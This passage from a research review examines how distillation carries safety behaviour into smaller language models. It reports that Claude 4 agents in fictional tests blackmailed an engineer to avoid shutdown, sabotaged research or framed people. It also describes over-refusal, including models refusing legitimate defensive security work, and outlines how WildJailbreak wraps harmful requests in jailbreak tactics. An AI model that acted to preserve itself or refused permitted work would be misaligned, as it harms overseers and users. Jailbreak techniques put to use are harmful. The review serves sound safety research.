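The report also mentions adding examples of refusals, but these were meant to reduce false statements. Teaching a model not to guess a person's birthday is different from teaching it not to help a stalker. The report doesn't disclose how many harmful, adversarial or borderline prompts Google used, or whether it used them in distillation or reinforcement learning.

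Google does list the policies that the training was meant to enforce, which cover child sexual abuse material, dangerous content such as instructions for real-world harm, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. It reports major improvements in every area of safety testing and minimal policy violations at all model sizes. If so, the smallest Gemma 4 models are about as safe as the largest by Google's own tests. But Google doesn't give the violation rates or a score for the teacher.

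The figures for the older Gemma 2 generation are more precise. Google trained both the 2B and 9B models partly by distillation. When Budathoki and colleagues tested the original models on SORRY-Bench, the 2B model was only 4 points less safe than the 9B model. It was also far safer than the student they made by distilling it again on harmless prompts with the chat template, but Google's training included far more than distillation.

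### Llama 3.2

Meta's small Llama 3.2 models, released in September 2024, show that distillation may have little to do with an in-house student's safety. According to Meta's model card, the company pruned Llama 3.1 8B to make models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. It then used the output probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as training targets to recover the performance lost in pruning.

The distillation happened during pretraining, so the students matched the teachers on ordinary documents, not on users' requests. Meta added safety afterward, through several rounds of supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. According to the model card, the safety data included adversarial and borderline prompts, some written by people and some by models.

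Meta had already reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) that its 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter one to reach comparable safety. The larger model was better at telling adversarial prompts from borderline ones, so it could refuse more of the adversarial prompts without also refusing the borderline ones.

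A developer that reuses its teacher's prompt mix for a much smaller student may therefore be using too few safety prompts. The student could also refuse more harmless requests than its teacher at the same level of safety. Meta's experiment used ordinary fine-tuning, though, and training on a good teacher's probabilities might reduce the amount of safety data that a small model needs.

### Separate safety training

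In-house students usually receive separate safety training, before or after distillation, which complicates almost any comparison with imitation models. Llama 3.2 is an extreme case. If a small Gemma model refuses more harmful requests than Vicuna, the reason could be harmful prompts in the distillation data, later reinforcement learning, filtered pretraining data, or several of these.

A fair test would compare the student immediately after distillation with a second student distilled without the safety prompts. None of these three developers reports this comparison. Their models can show that small students can be safe, but not how much the prompts used in distillation contributed.

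### Two published prompt mixes

The Allen Institute for AI published the whole prompt mix for Tulu 3, a set of chat models built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. *Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) lists 939,344 prompts for supervised fine-tuning. Of these, 11.8% come from three datasets that deal with safety or with requests a model should not simply carry out: 50,000 from WildJailbreak, 50,000 from WildGuardMix and 10,983 from CoCoNot. Many of the prompts taken from these datasets are harmless but resemble harmful ones.

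Besides harmful requests, CoCoNot includes questions that rest on a false premise, requests that leave out necessary information and tasks that a text model can't do. Its developers, Brahman, Kumar and colleagues (2024), argue in *The Art of Saying No* that a model shouldn't blindly comply with any of these. The right response is often a correction or a question, so a model trained on the data can learn more than one way to decline.

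Lambert and colleagues also trained a version of Tulu 3 without the safety data. It scored lower on safety and about the same on other skills. They also found that contrasting prompts, such as those in CoCoNot, helped prevent over-refusal. The comparison is direct evidence that safety prompts in a large mix can make a model safer with little effect on its other abilities. But Tulu 3 is not in-house distillation, because many of its answers came from other companies' models, including GPT-4o.

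Nvidia's 2025 Llama-Nemotron post-training dataset has a very different balance. It consists mainly of answers written by open models such as DeepSeek-R1, and Nvidia used it in building its own reasoning models.

| Dataset | All examples | Safety examples | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 939,344 | 110,983 | 11.8% |
| Llama-Nemotron | 33,011,757 | 31,426 | 0.1% |

Tulu 3 has about 3.5 times as many safety examples as Llama-Nemotron, but they make up a share of its data about 124 times as large. About 97% of the Llama-Nemotron examples are mathematics or code, often with several solutions to the same problem. The share of safety examples used in training may differ from their share in the files, since a developer can repeat them or use only some of the mathematics.

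A closed developer that wants a general assistant might choose a mix like Tulu 3's, and one that wants a reasoning model might choose a mix like Nvidia's. Even Nvidia's 0.1% share of safety examples is about ten times the share of flagged prompts in Alpaca. Nvidia's examples were also selected for safety, so their answers are probably much better than the ones Alpaca contains by accident.

### How WildJailbreak makes its prompts

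WildJailbreak shows how a developer can produce harmful prompts in bulk without waiting for users to send them. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *WildTeaming at Scale*. The dataset has about 262,000 examples of four kinds:

- **Direct harmful prompts** ask openly for something harmful. GPT-4 wrote them to cover a list of risk categories.
- **Adversarial harmful prompts** hide such a request. The researchers used GPT-4 to extract jailbreak tactics from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, such as role-play or a claim that the request is for research. A model then rewrote each direct request with a few of these tactics, and filters removed results that had drifted off topic or become harmless.
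- **Direct harmless prompts** resemble harmful ones in wording or subject, as "How do I blow up a balloon?" does.
- **Adversarial harmless prompts** use the same tactics as the jailbreaks but ask for something acceptable.

There are about 50,000 direct prompts of each kind, harmful and harmless, and about 80,000 adversarial prompts of each kind. Without the adversarial harmless prompts, a student model could learn to refuse every long role-play script instead of finding the request inside it.

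The researchers took the tactics from the chat logs but did not use the logged answers, including those to jailbreaks that worked. The process also keeps the near-identical pairs that Alpaca's filter for repeated wording would have removed.

Training on direct prompts alone gave less protection against adversarial ones, and training on all four kinds produced the most balanced models. A developer that adds only direct requests and refusals to its mix may therefore train a student that scores well on AdvBench but is still easy to jailbreak.

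### Sending harmful prompts to a separate teacher

Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, train a student with two teachers. A label on each training example determines which teacher the student learns from. Harmful prompts go to the safety teacher, and ordinary tasks go to the task teacher.

Guo and colleagues designed the method to repair a damaged model. In their scenario, someone supplies fine-tuning data that teach a useful skill, such as writing database queries, but also include harmful examples. The resulting model has the skill but also answers harmful requests. The method uses the original aligned model as the safety teacher and the damaged model as the task teacher. The student starts as a copy of the damaged model.

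At each token, the student matches the teacher's probabilities for the K most likely tokens. A final term compares the total probability that each model gives to everything else:

loss at token t = sum over the top K tokens v of q(v) × log( q(v) / p(v) ) + q_rest × log( q_rest / p_rest )

q is the probability from the teacher used for that example, and p is the student's. Comparing only K tokens instead of the whole vocabulary keeps most of the information in the teacher's probabilities. K was 50 in the teacher comparison described below. Despite the method's name, the published algorithm has no step in which the student writes its own answers, so it seems closer to ordinary distillation on stored text.

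To test the method, Guo and colleagues damaged three chat models by training each on 1,500 harmful examples. They then repaired the models with a mix that included harmful prompts and measured the unsafe-response rate on 700 new harmful prompts. The table gives results for models that also learned to write database queries. The ranges cover three prompt formats in the harmful training data. The repair and the final test used the models' normal chat format.

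| Model | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (safety teacher) | 1.7% | 9.3% | 2.4% |
| Damaged | 62–65% | 60–62% | 62–63% |
| Repaired student | 2.1–2.4% | 6.6–11.1% | 5.1–5.6% |

The students scored within a few points of their safety teachers and kept the new skill. The repaired Llama wrote 60% to 63% of the queries correctly, compared with about 61% for the damaged version.

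The harmful prompts must have produced this recovery. The student started as an exact copy of the task teacher, so its loss on the ordinary tasks was zero and those examples alone could not have changed it. We can't infer from this what effect a safe teacher's answers to harmless prompts would have had, because the unsafe teacher handled the ordinary tasks.

When Guo and colleagues trained Llama with only the safety teacher and harmful prompts, its unsafe rate in the chat format was 1.9%, but its accuracy on database queries was 53.6%, compared with 61.7% with both teachers. Using a task teacher that had never seen the harmful data raised accuracy to 66.7%, with an unsafe rate of 2.4%. The student's safety seems to have depended on the safety teacher and its skill on the task teacher.

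The amount of data mattered less predictably:

| Task examples | Harmful prompts | Harmful share | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 50% | 17.6% |
| 1,250 | 250 | 17% | 2.4% |
| 2,500 | 750 | 23% | 9.3% |
| 5,000 | 1,500 | 23% | 1.8% |

The first two mixes had almost the same number of harmful prompts, but the second, where they made up a smaller share, did much better. It also had nearly three times as many examples in total, so the student had more training. Tripling the number of harmful prompts to 750 made the result worse. Because results vary this much between runs, the table doesn't show whether the number or the share of harmful prompts matters more. It does show that about 250 harmful prompts can be enough for a model that used to refuse.

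The student also inherited its teacher's weaknesses. When Guo and colleagues tested the repaired Llama in a minimal format without the usual chat markers, its unsafe rate rose from 2.4% to 19.7%, which they treat as a limit of the repair. But the original Llama's rate in that format was already 18.6%, so the student was almost exactly as safe as its teacher in both formats.

The method could suit ordinary in-house distillation, since a company could send coding prompts to its best coding model and harmful prompts to its most careful one. Guo and colleagues' results are only weak evidence that this would work. Their student had nearly the same weights as the safety teacher and had only recently lost its refusals, so it had less to learn than a new, smaller student would.

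### Whether every kind of harmful prompt has to be covered

No prompt mix can include every harmful request, so developers depend on safety training to generalise. Anthropic found a large gap in its coverage when it trained the Claude 4 models. Almost all of its safety data was ordinary chats, with no examples of tool use. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models acting as agents sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

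Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that the gap was largely responsible. They suggest that when a model's safety data do not cover a situation, it reverts to habits from pretraining, which in this case may have come from science fiction about dangerous AI. If so, a distilled student's behaviour on the kinds of prompts missing from its training data should depend heavily on its base model, which fits the results for the raw students discussed earlier.

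They then tried several ways to close the gap in Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour in three kinds of scenario (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime).

| Additional training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 scenarios like the test, with safe answers | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that reason about ethics | About 3% |
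| A larger set of the same kind (85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite of the answers | 19% |

The first attempt used thousands of scenarios much like the test, each with a safe action, but it helped only a little. Better answers to similar scenarios helped far more, so the missing prompts were only part of the problem.

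The advice data contained no scenarios like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, without using tools. Training on it worked as well as training on the larger set of test-like scenarios, with about a twenty-eighth of the tokens. It also improved behaviour on a separate, broader set of automated safety tests, where the test-like scenarios helped little. The advice data depended on careful answers too. In the final step of making them, a Claude model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's written account of how Claude should behave. Leaving out that step removed most of the benefit.

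Kutasov and colleagues also added descriptions of unneeded tools and more varied system prompts to existing harmful prompts, leaving the users' requests unchanged. Reinforcement learning on this mix improved behaviour in the agent scenarios faster than training on the plain chat version did. Coverage therefore depends on the format around a request as well as its subject, as the results with and without chat templates also suggested.

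These experiments used models that already had extensive safety training. Advice about ethics may have worked because Claude already had a character to build on, and a student without that training has much less to build on. The tests also measured what a model does on its own initiative, which is different from refusing a user's request for malware.

Other evidence suggests that safety training often carries over to similar problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten faults, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These tests covered the same ten faults, so they show less about faults that the training did not target.

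Safety transferred less reliably to new kinds of situations in a distillation experiment. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) examines small agents that break a rule after seeing an earlier case in which a similar action was correct. Distillation made all six students safe on new examples of the situations they were trained on. The researchers also tested five of the students on families of situations left out of training, and only three stayed safe.

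Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic about Anthropic's own models and writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues report the same problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Training on test-like scenarios brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but the model misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

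The two accounts are compatible if the result depends on what the answers teach. Answers that explain why an action is right may carry over to more situations than answers that only show safe actions, which may teach a narrow habit. Anthropic reports a related result from *Model Spec Midtraining*, in which teaching a model the content of its written guidelines before alignment training improved how it generalised from that training.

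If the same holds for distillation, a teacher that gives its reasons would be more useful than one that refuses in a stock phrase, and a developer could leave some gaps in its prompt mix. The developer would still need to test the student on kinds of requests that the mix left out, because a student that rarely gives unsafe responses to familiar prompts could fail on unfamiliar ones.

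## Three attempts to add a teacher's answers to harmful prompts

If imitation models are unsafe because their data lack harmful prompts, adding such prompts with a teacher's answers should make them safer. Three experiments tested this. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2024), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, added GPT-3.5's answers to harmful prompts to the Alpaca data. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-1*, trained DeepSeek-R1's existing students on new answers from R1 to make them safer. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* trained three aligned students on answers from o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model.

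GPT-3.5's and R1's answers made the students much safer. o1-mini's answers made two of its three students clearly less safe.

| | Safety-Tuned LLaMAs | STAR-1 | o1-mini experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 100 to 2,000 | 1,000 | About 28,000 |
| Other training data | 20,000 Alpaca examples | None | None |
| Teacher | GPT-3.5 | R1, with written policies | o1-mini |
| Students | Raw LLaMA and Falcon models | Five models distilled from R1 | Aligned Llama, Gemma and Qwen models |
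| Unsafe responses | Large fall | Fell by 28 to 55 points | Rose by 1 to 17 points |
| Loss of ability | Almost none | 1 point on average | 5 to 8 points in mathematics |
| Over-refusal | More than half of test prompts with 2,000 examples | About 31% of test prompts | Not measured |

### GPT-3.5's refusals in the Alpaca data

Bianchi and colleagues randomly selected 2,000 questions from Anthropic's published red-team prompts and had GPT-3.5 answer them. They reviewed the answers by hand, and most were refusals. They also had GPT-3.5 turn each question into an instruction, so that "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide. They then mixed 100 to 2,000 of these examples with 20,000 from a cleaned copy of Alpaca and fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on the mix, using only two GPUs.

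When the model was trained without the safety examples, 44 of the 50 answers read by hand were unsafe. Harmfulness scores from an automatic judge started to fall with 100 safety examples (0.5% of the mix) and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000 (2.4% to 4.8%). LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B showed the same pattern.

Adding 2,000 safety examples barely reduced the student's abilities. Its score fell from 77.2% to 77.1% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 79.7% to 79.3% on PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects.

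The models are long obsolete, but this is still the simplest test of the missing-prompts explanation for a raw student, because the training sets differed only in the number of safety examples. However, Bianchi and colleagues tested only direct requests, not jailbreaks, and they expected that experts would find jailbreaks that worked.

Students trained on the original questions complied with harmful instructions more often than students trained on the same questions rewritten as instructions. Even the student trained without safety data usually gave a safe answer when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it would write an argument for that claim on request.

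Bianchi and colleagues also tested Guanaco, a model fine-tuned on part of the Open Assistant data. It gave unsafe answers to 24 of 50 prompts, compared with 44 for the Alpaca-trained LLaMA. Open Assistant has a much larger share of flagged prompts than Alpaca, so the difference fits the coverage argument. But they ran Guanaco with a system prompt almost identical to Vicuna's, and such a prompt can make even an untuned model refuse more.

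### Refusals without the prompts

The student models may have needed the refusals more than the prompts. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) trained base models on up to 500 of the refusals from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* without the harmful prompts. The models still learned to refuse harmful requests. Their refusal rates approached those of models trained on prompt-response pairs, although they needed more examples, and both kinds of model wrongly refused about the same number of harmless prompts.

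This works partly because the refusals describe the request. GPT-3.5's answer to the burglary request says it cannot help with breaking into someone's house, so a model can infer the request from the answer. An and colleagues did not test refusals that give no reason, which would carry much less information. Their result suggests that a base model already recognises many harmful requests and mainly has to learn that an assistant refuses them.

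### How STAR-1 selected 1,000 examples

Wang and colleagues put much more work into each example:

1. They collected 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 public sources and removed duplicates and near-duplicates, which left 40,961.
2. They wrote a policy for each of eight categories of harm, such as privacy and self-harm, with rules on how to respond.
3. GPT-4o sorted the instructions into categories, and R1 answered each one with the relevant policy in its prompt.
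4. GPT-4o scored every answer and its reasoning from 0 to 10 for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 answers got full marks on all three.
5. Wang and colleagues cut these to 1,000 while keeping a balance of categories and sources.

They therefore kept only 2.4% of R1's answers. Training the 8-billion-parameter student on those took 45 minutes on eight A5000 GPUs, so collecting and scoring all of R1's answers probably cost more.

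The table shows the average share of safe responses on four tests, including StrongReject and WildJailbreak, and the average score on five tests of mathematics, code, science and general knowledge. The chat versions are Qwen's and Meta's own safety-trained models of the same size.

| R1 student | Safe before | Safe after | Chat version, safe | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
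| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 81.6% | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 80.7% | 60.4% | 57.4% |
| Llama 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 85.0% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
| Qwen 14B | 64.5% | 95.6% | 86.5% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4% | 96.1% | 88.0% | 74.8% | 76.1% |

Every student ended up safer on these tests than the chat version. The losses in reasoning are small, and some may be noise. One of the five reasoning tests has only 30 problems, so the 7B student's fall from 46.7% to 40.0% on it means two fewer correct answers.

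The quality of the answers mattered more than the number of prompts. Wang and colleagues also trained the 7B student on all 40,000 examples in SafeChain. It then gave safe responses 70.6% of the time, compared with 93.3% after training on STAR-1's 1,000 examples and 83.9% after training on 1,000 lower-scoring examples made by the same process.

### What R1 teaches without a policy

STAR-1 comes close to a direct test of what DeepSeek left out, because it uses the same teacher, R1, with new prompts. But R1 had a policy in its prompt when it wrote the answers, so the students learned from more careful answers than R1 normally gives.

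Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, also tested R1's ordinary answers. They combined 200 harmful questions from HarmBench with 20 jailbreak templates, collected R1's responses and used a classifier to discard the unsafe ones. They trained each student on 1,000 of the remaining responses, along with 100 harmless prompts. They then repeated the experiment with guided answers, telling R1 to look for risks and to refuse harmful requests at once, without considering other ways to help.

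The test used 50 questions from AdvBench, asked directly and with two kinds of jailbreak. The table shows the average unsafe-response rate.

| Student | Before | R1's ordinary safe answers | R1's guided answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 63.3% | 38.0% | 6.7% |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 60.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 52.0% | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.0% | 58.0% | 6.7% |

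Training on R1's ordinary answers reduced unsafe responses by about 40% in each of its own students, and training on the guided answers reduced them by about 90% or more. With the ordinary answers, the 7B student's unsafe rate fell from 60% to 20% on direct questions, but only from 66% to 54% against PAIR, an attack that keeps revising its prompt until the model complies.

So if DeepSeek had added harmful prompts with R1's safe answers, its students would probably have refused many more direct requests but, like R1, would still have been easy to jailbreak.

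Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause in R1's reasoning. R1 often rejected the harmful request itself but wavered over the harmless-looking story around it, for example over whether to play the character the jailbreak described. They call this weak vacillation. The safety classifier did not remove these responses because they contained nothing harmful, so their share of the data rose from 33% to 66% after filtering.

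Zhang and colleagues compared training sets of 250 examples each to test whether these responses caused the damage. Removing every other kind of flawed reasoning did not help, but removing weak vacillation as well lowered the attack success rate from 45% to 21%. A dataset filtered only for safety can therefore still teach a student model to hesitate.

### Why o1-mini's answers did not help

The o1-mini experiment used 28,190 prompts from XSafety, a collection of harmful and sensitive prompts in ten languages. The researchers fine-tuned the students on o1-mini's answers as is, for two passes with LoRA. They then tested the students on MultiJail, which has 3,150 prompts, also in ten languages, and used GPT-4o as the judge.

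o1-mini gave unsafe responses to 3.1% of the test prompts, fewer than any student. The table shows the students' rates and their GSM8K scores. For the "simple refusals" columns, the researchers trained only on o1-mini's short, direct refusals.

| Student | Unsafe before | All answers | Simple refusals | GSM8K before | All answers | Simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% | 70.4% | 62.6% | 61.5% |
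| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% | 60.6% | 53.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% | 92.1% | 87.5% | 87.7% |

The rise for Llama could easily be chance, since its rate was about 12% in three other runs. The rates for Gemma and Qwen rose in all five runs of each model. The rate also rose in larger students, from 4.8% to 11.6% for Gemma 3 12B and from 3.2% to 11.6% for Llama 2 13B.

The researchers suggest three causes that could reinforce each other. The students may have forgotten some of their earlier safety training, and they may have magnified o1-mini's weaknesses. The third possible cause is "boundary" refusals, which are technically safe but discuss a harmful subject at length.

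For example, when a user asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, o1-mini's answer mentioned public works and employment but explained why they could not be separated from his crimes. The Gemma student's answer began in a similar way and then listed some of the ideas. The student had learned the form of o1-mini's answer but not how to judge where to stop.

A language model classified 57.2% of o1-mini's answers as simple refusals, 33.1% as boundary refusals and 9.7% as neither. Training on the simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen safer than they were at the start and cut Gemma's increase in harmfulness by more than half.

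This supports the boundary explanation but doesn't establish it, because the researchers also removed the 2,734 answers in the "neither" group, which included nonsense and any answers that complied with a harmful request. If o1-mini was unsafe as often on XSafety as on the test, it gave about 870 unsafe answers. That could be enough to affect the students, since Guo and colleagues needed only 1,500 harmful examples to damage their chat models. The dataset of simple refusals was also 43% smaller, so these students had less training that could weaken their earlier behavior.

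Boundary refusals also can't directly explain every failure. For example, when a user asked in Korean about sending anthrax by post, o1-mini refused outright, but the Llama student recommended wearing gloves.

Filtering did little to restore the students' mathematical ability, which suggests that the loss has a separate cause. The researchers did not measure over-refusal, so some of the gain from simple refusals may have come with more refusals of harmless requests.

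### What separates the successes from the failure

The o1-mini students were already aligned, while the students in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* were raw and those in *STAR-1* had started from base models. Aligned students can still benefit. When Wang and colleagues trained three aligned chat models on STAR-1, the models' share of safe responses rose from 81–85% to 91–94%. But an aligned student has less to gain. Even if Gemma 2 had copied o1-mini perfectly, its unsafe rate would have fallen by only 2 points.

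Language is also a weak explanation. Six of the ten test languages were missing from the training data, but Gemma's unsafe rate rose by 14 points even across Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, for which models have plenty of text. Language does affect how to interpret Qwen's result. Before training, Qwen gave irrelevant or garbled answers to 87% of the Swahili prompts, and the judge didn't count those as unsafe. After training, it wrote more coherent Swahili, and more of its answers were harmful.

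Similarity between the training and test prompts may have inflated STAR-1's results. Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that AdvBench and HarmBench, which many later safety datasets build on, rely heavily on obvious trigger words and near-identical prompts. STAR-1 took some of its prompts from HarmBench, and two of its four tests, StrongReject and JailbreakBench, derive from these older collections. A student could do well on those two tests by learning to refuse prompts with phrases about stealing or hacking. However, the R1 students also improved by an average of 35 points on WildJailbreak, whose prompts hide the harmful request.

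Whether the teacher's reasoning helps depends on the student. When Wang and colleagues trained the 7B R1 student on only the final answers in STAR-1, 79.2% of its responses were safe, compared with 93.3% when the reasoning was included. For the 1.5B student, the figures were 54.1% and 90.3%. Ordinary chat models did slightly better without the reasoning. Students seem to learn most from refusals written in the same form as their usual answers.

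The reasoning does not need to be long. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, training on short reasoning from GPT-4o lowered the 7B R1 student's unsafe rate to 7.3%, about the same as with R1's guided answers. Training on a fixed refusal with an empty reasoning section left the rate unchanged at 63.3% and cut the 32B student's score on a mathematics test from 92.2% to 52.2%.

Filtering is the explanation that best fits the results. Bianchi and colleagues checked GPT-3.5's answers by hand, and Wang and colleagues discarded almost all of R1's, but the o1-mini students trained on everything their teacher wrote. Better filtering also improved the results within each of the later experiments. The filter has to check for clear decisions as well as safe content, because weak vacillation and boundary refusals both pass an ordinary safety check.

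The amount of training may have contributed too. The o1-mini students were trained on roughly ten times as many examples as the STAR-1 students, counting repeats. Training the same students on 1,000 of o1-mini's clearest refusals would help separate the effect of the amount of training from the effect of data quality.

### Over-refusal as a cost of crude additions

Adding refusals can also teach a student to refuse too much. Bianchi and colleagues' LLaMA, trained with 2,000 safety examples, responded badly to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about killing weeds. The 20,000 ordinary Alpaca examples in the same mix did not prevent this.

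Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. A harmful training prompt usually contains harmless wording as well. For example, a request for help creating a fake testimonial video also contains the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video", and the student may learn to associate those phrases with refusing too.

One test used GPT-4o to rewrite each harmful training prompt as a harmless one, keeping as much of the original wording as possible. Before safety training, a Llama 3 model that had been modified to remove its refusals refused 4% of these rewritten prompts. After safety training it refused 71%, even though the training included harmless examples. It refused 45% of much looser paraphrases, so it refused less often when the wording was further from the training data.

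The rewritten prompts can also serve as a remedy. Xue and colleagues trained the same model on refusals plus either about 22,000 Alpaca examples or 248 of the rewritten prompts paired with helpful answers.

| Llama 3 without its refusals | Before | Refusals + Alpaca | Refusals + rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe on SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Refused GSM8K problems | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
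| Refused hard borderline prompts (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |

With the Alpaca examples, the model refused nearly everything, including school mathematics, so its 1.4% unsafe rate means little. The 248 matched prompts prevented far more of these refusals than a dataset almost 90 times as large, but the model still refused most of the borderline prompts. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. This method can misjudge individual answers but is unlikely to explain differences this large.

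STAR-1 had a milder form of the problem. Two of its students refused about 31% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, an over-refusal test. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write harmless variants of STAR-1's prompts and R1 answer them. Adding 915 of these pairs lowered over-refusal to about 22%, but the share of safe responses also fell, from 94.0% to 90.3%.

Zhang and colleagues got a larger effect from just 100 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The same student's over-refusal rate was as high as 54.7% without these prompts and 12% or less with them. But the prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts, so the benefit may be smaller on other prompts.

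A developer can also use the student's own answers. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes sampling four answers to each harmless prompt that looks like a jailbreak, and training on one that isn't a refusal. The 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time, and the method kept 91% of the prompts, so the model must have refused the other 9% all four times. If its refusals had been spread evenly across prompts, this would have happened to only about one prompt in 1,000. The method drops the harmless prompts that the model refuses most consistently, which are the ones where a teacher's answers would be most useful.

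### When a refusal is the wrong lesson

For dual-use prompts, a teacher's refusal may be a mistake. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt had a legitimate purpose, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting answers too vague to be useful as refusals.

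The models refused 30.5% of prompts with terms such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of other prompts. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most often, at 19.5%, followed by GPT-4o at 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B at 6.6%. All three date from 2024, so newer teachers may do better.

Explaining the purpose of a request made the models more likely to refuse it. They refused 21.8% of prompts in which users said they were authorised or on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When Campbell and colleagues removed these statements from the same prompts, the rate fell to 13.7%. Jailbreaks often include false claims of authority, so the models may have learned to treat any such claim as suspicious.

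The models did more than match keywords. They seem to refuse requests that are broadly similar to harmful ones, much as Xue and colleagues' students did. A classifier that used the overall meaning of a prompt predicted refusals fairly well (0.83, where 0.5 is chance), while one that used only the security terms and claims of authorisation did little better than guessing (0.57).

A student trained on these answers would learn to refuse to help people defend their own networks. A filter that checks only for safety would not remove the mistaken refusals, because they contain nothing unsafe. Keeping only simple refusals, as in the o1-mini experiment, would make the problem worse. Some of the boundary answers the researchers removed resemble good answers to dual-use prompts, since they discuss the subject but leave out the dangerous part.

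The o1-mini results suggest that students of 2 to 14 billion parameters learn to engage with harmful prompts from such answers more easily than they learn to hold back. STAR-1 may teach both better, because its policies allow responses other than refusal, such as leaving out personal details, and R1's reasoning explains which rule applies. But Wang and colleagues built the dataset from harmful requests and tested whether students answered safely or refused too much. They did not test whether students gave the useful part of an answer and withheld the rest.
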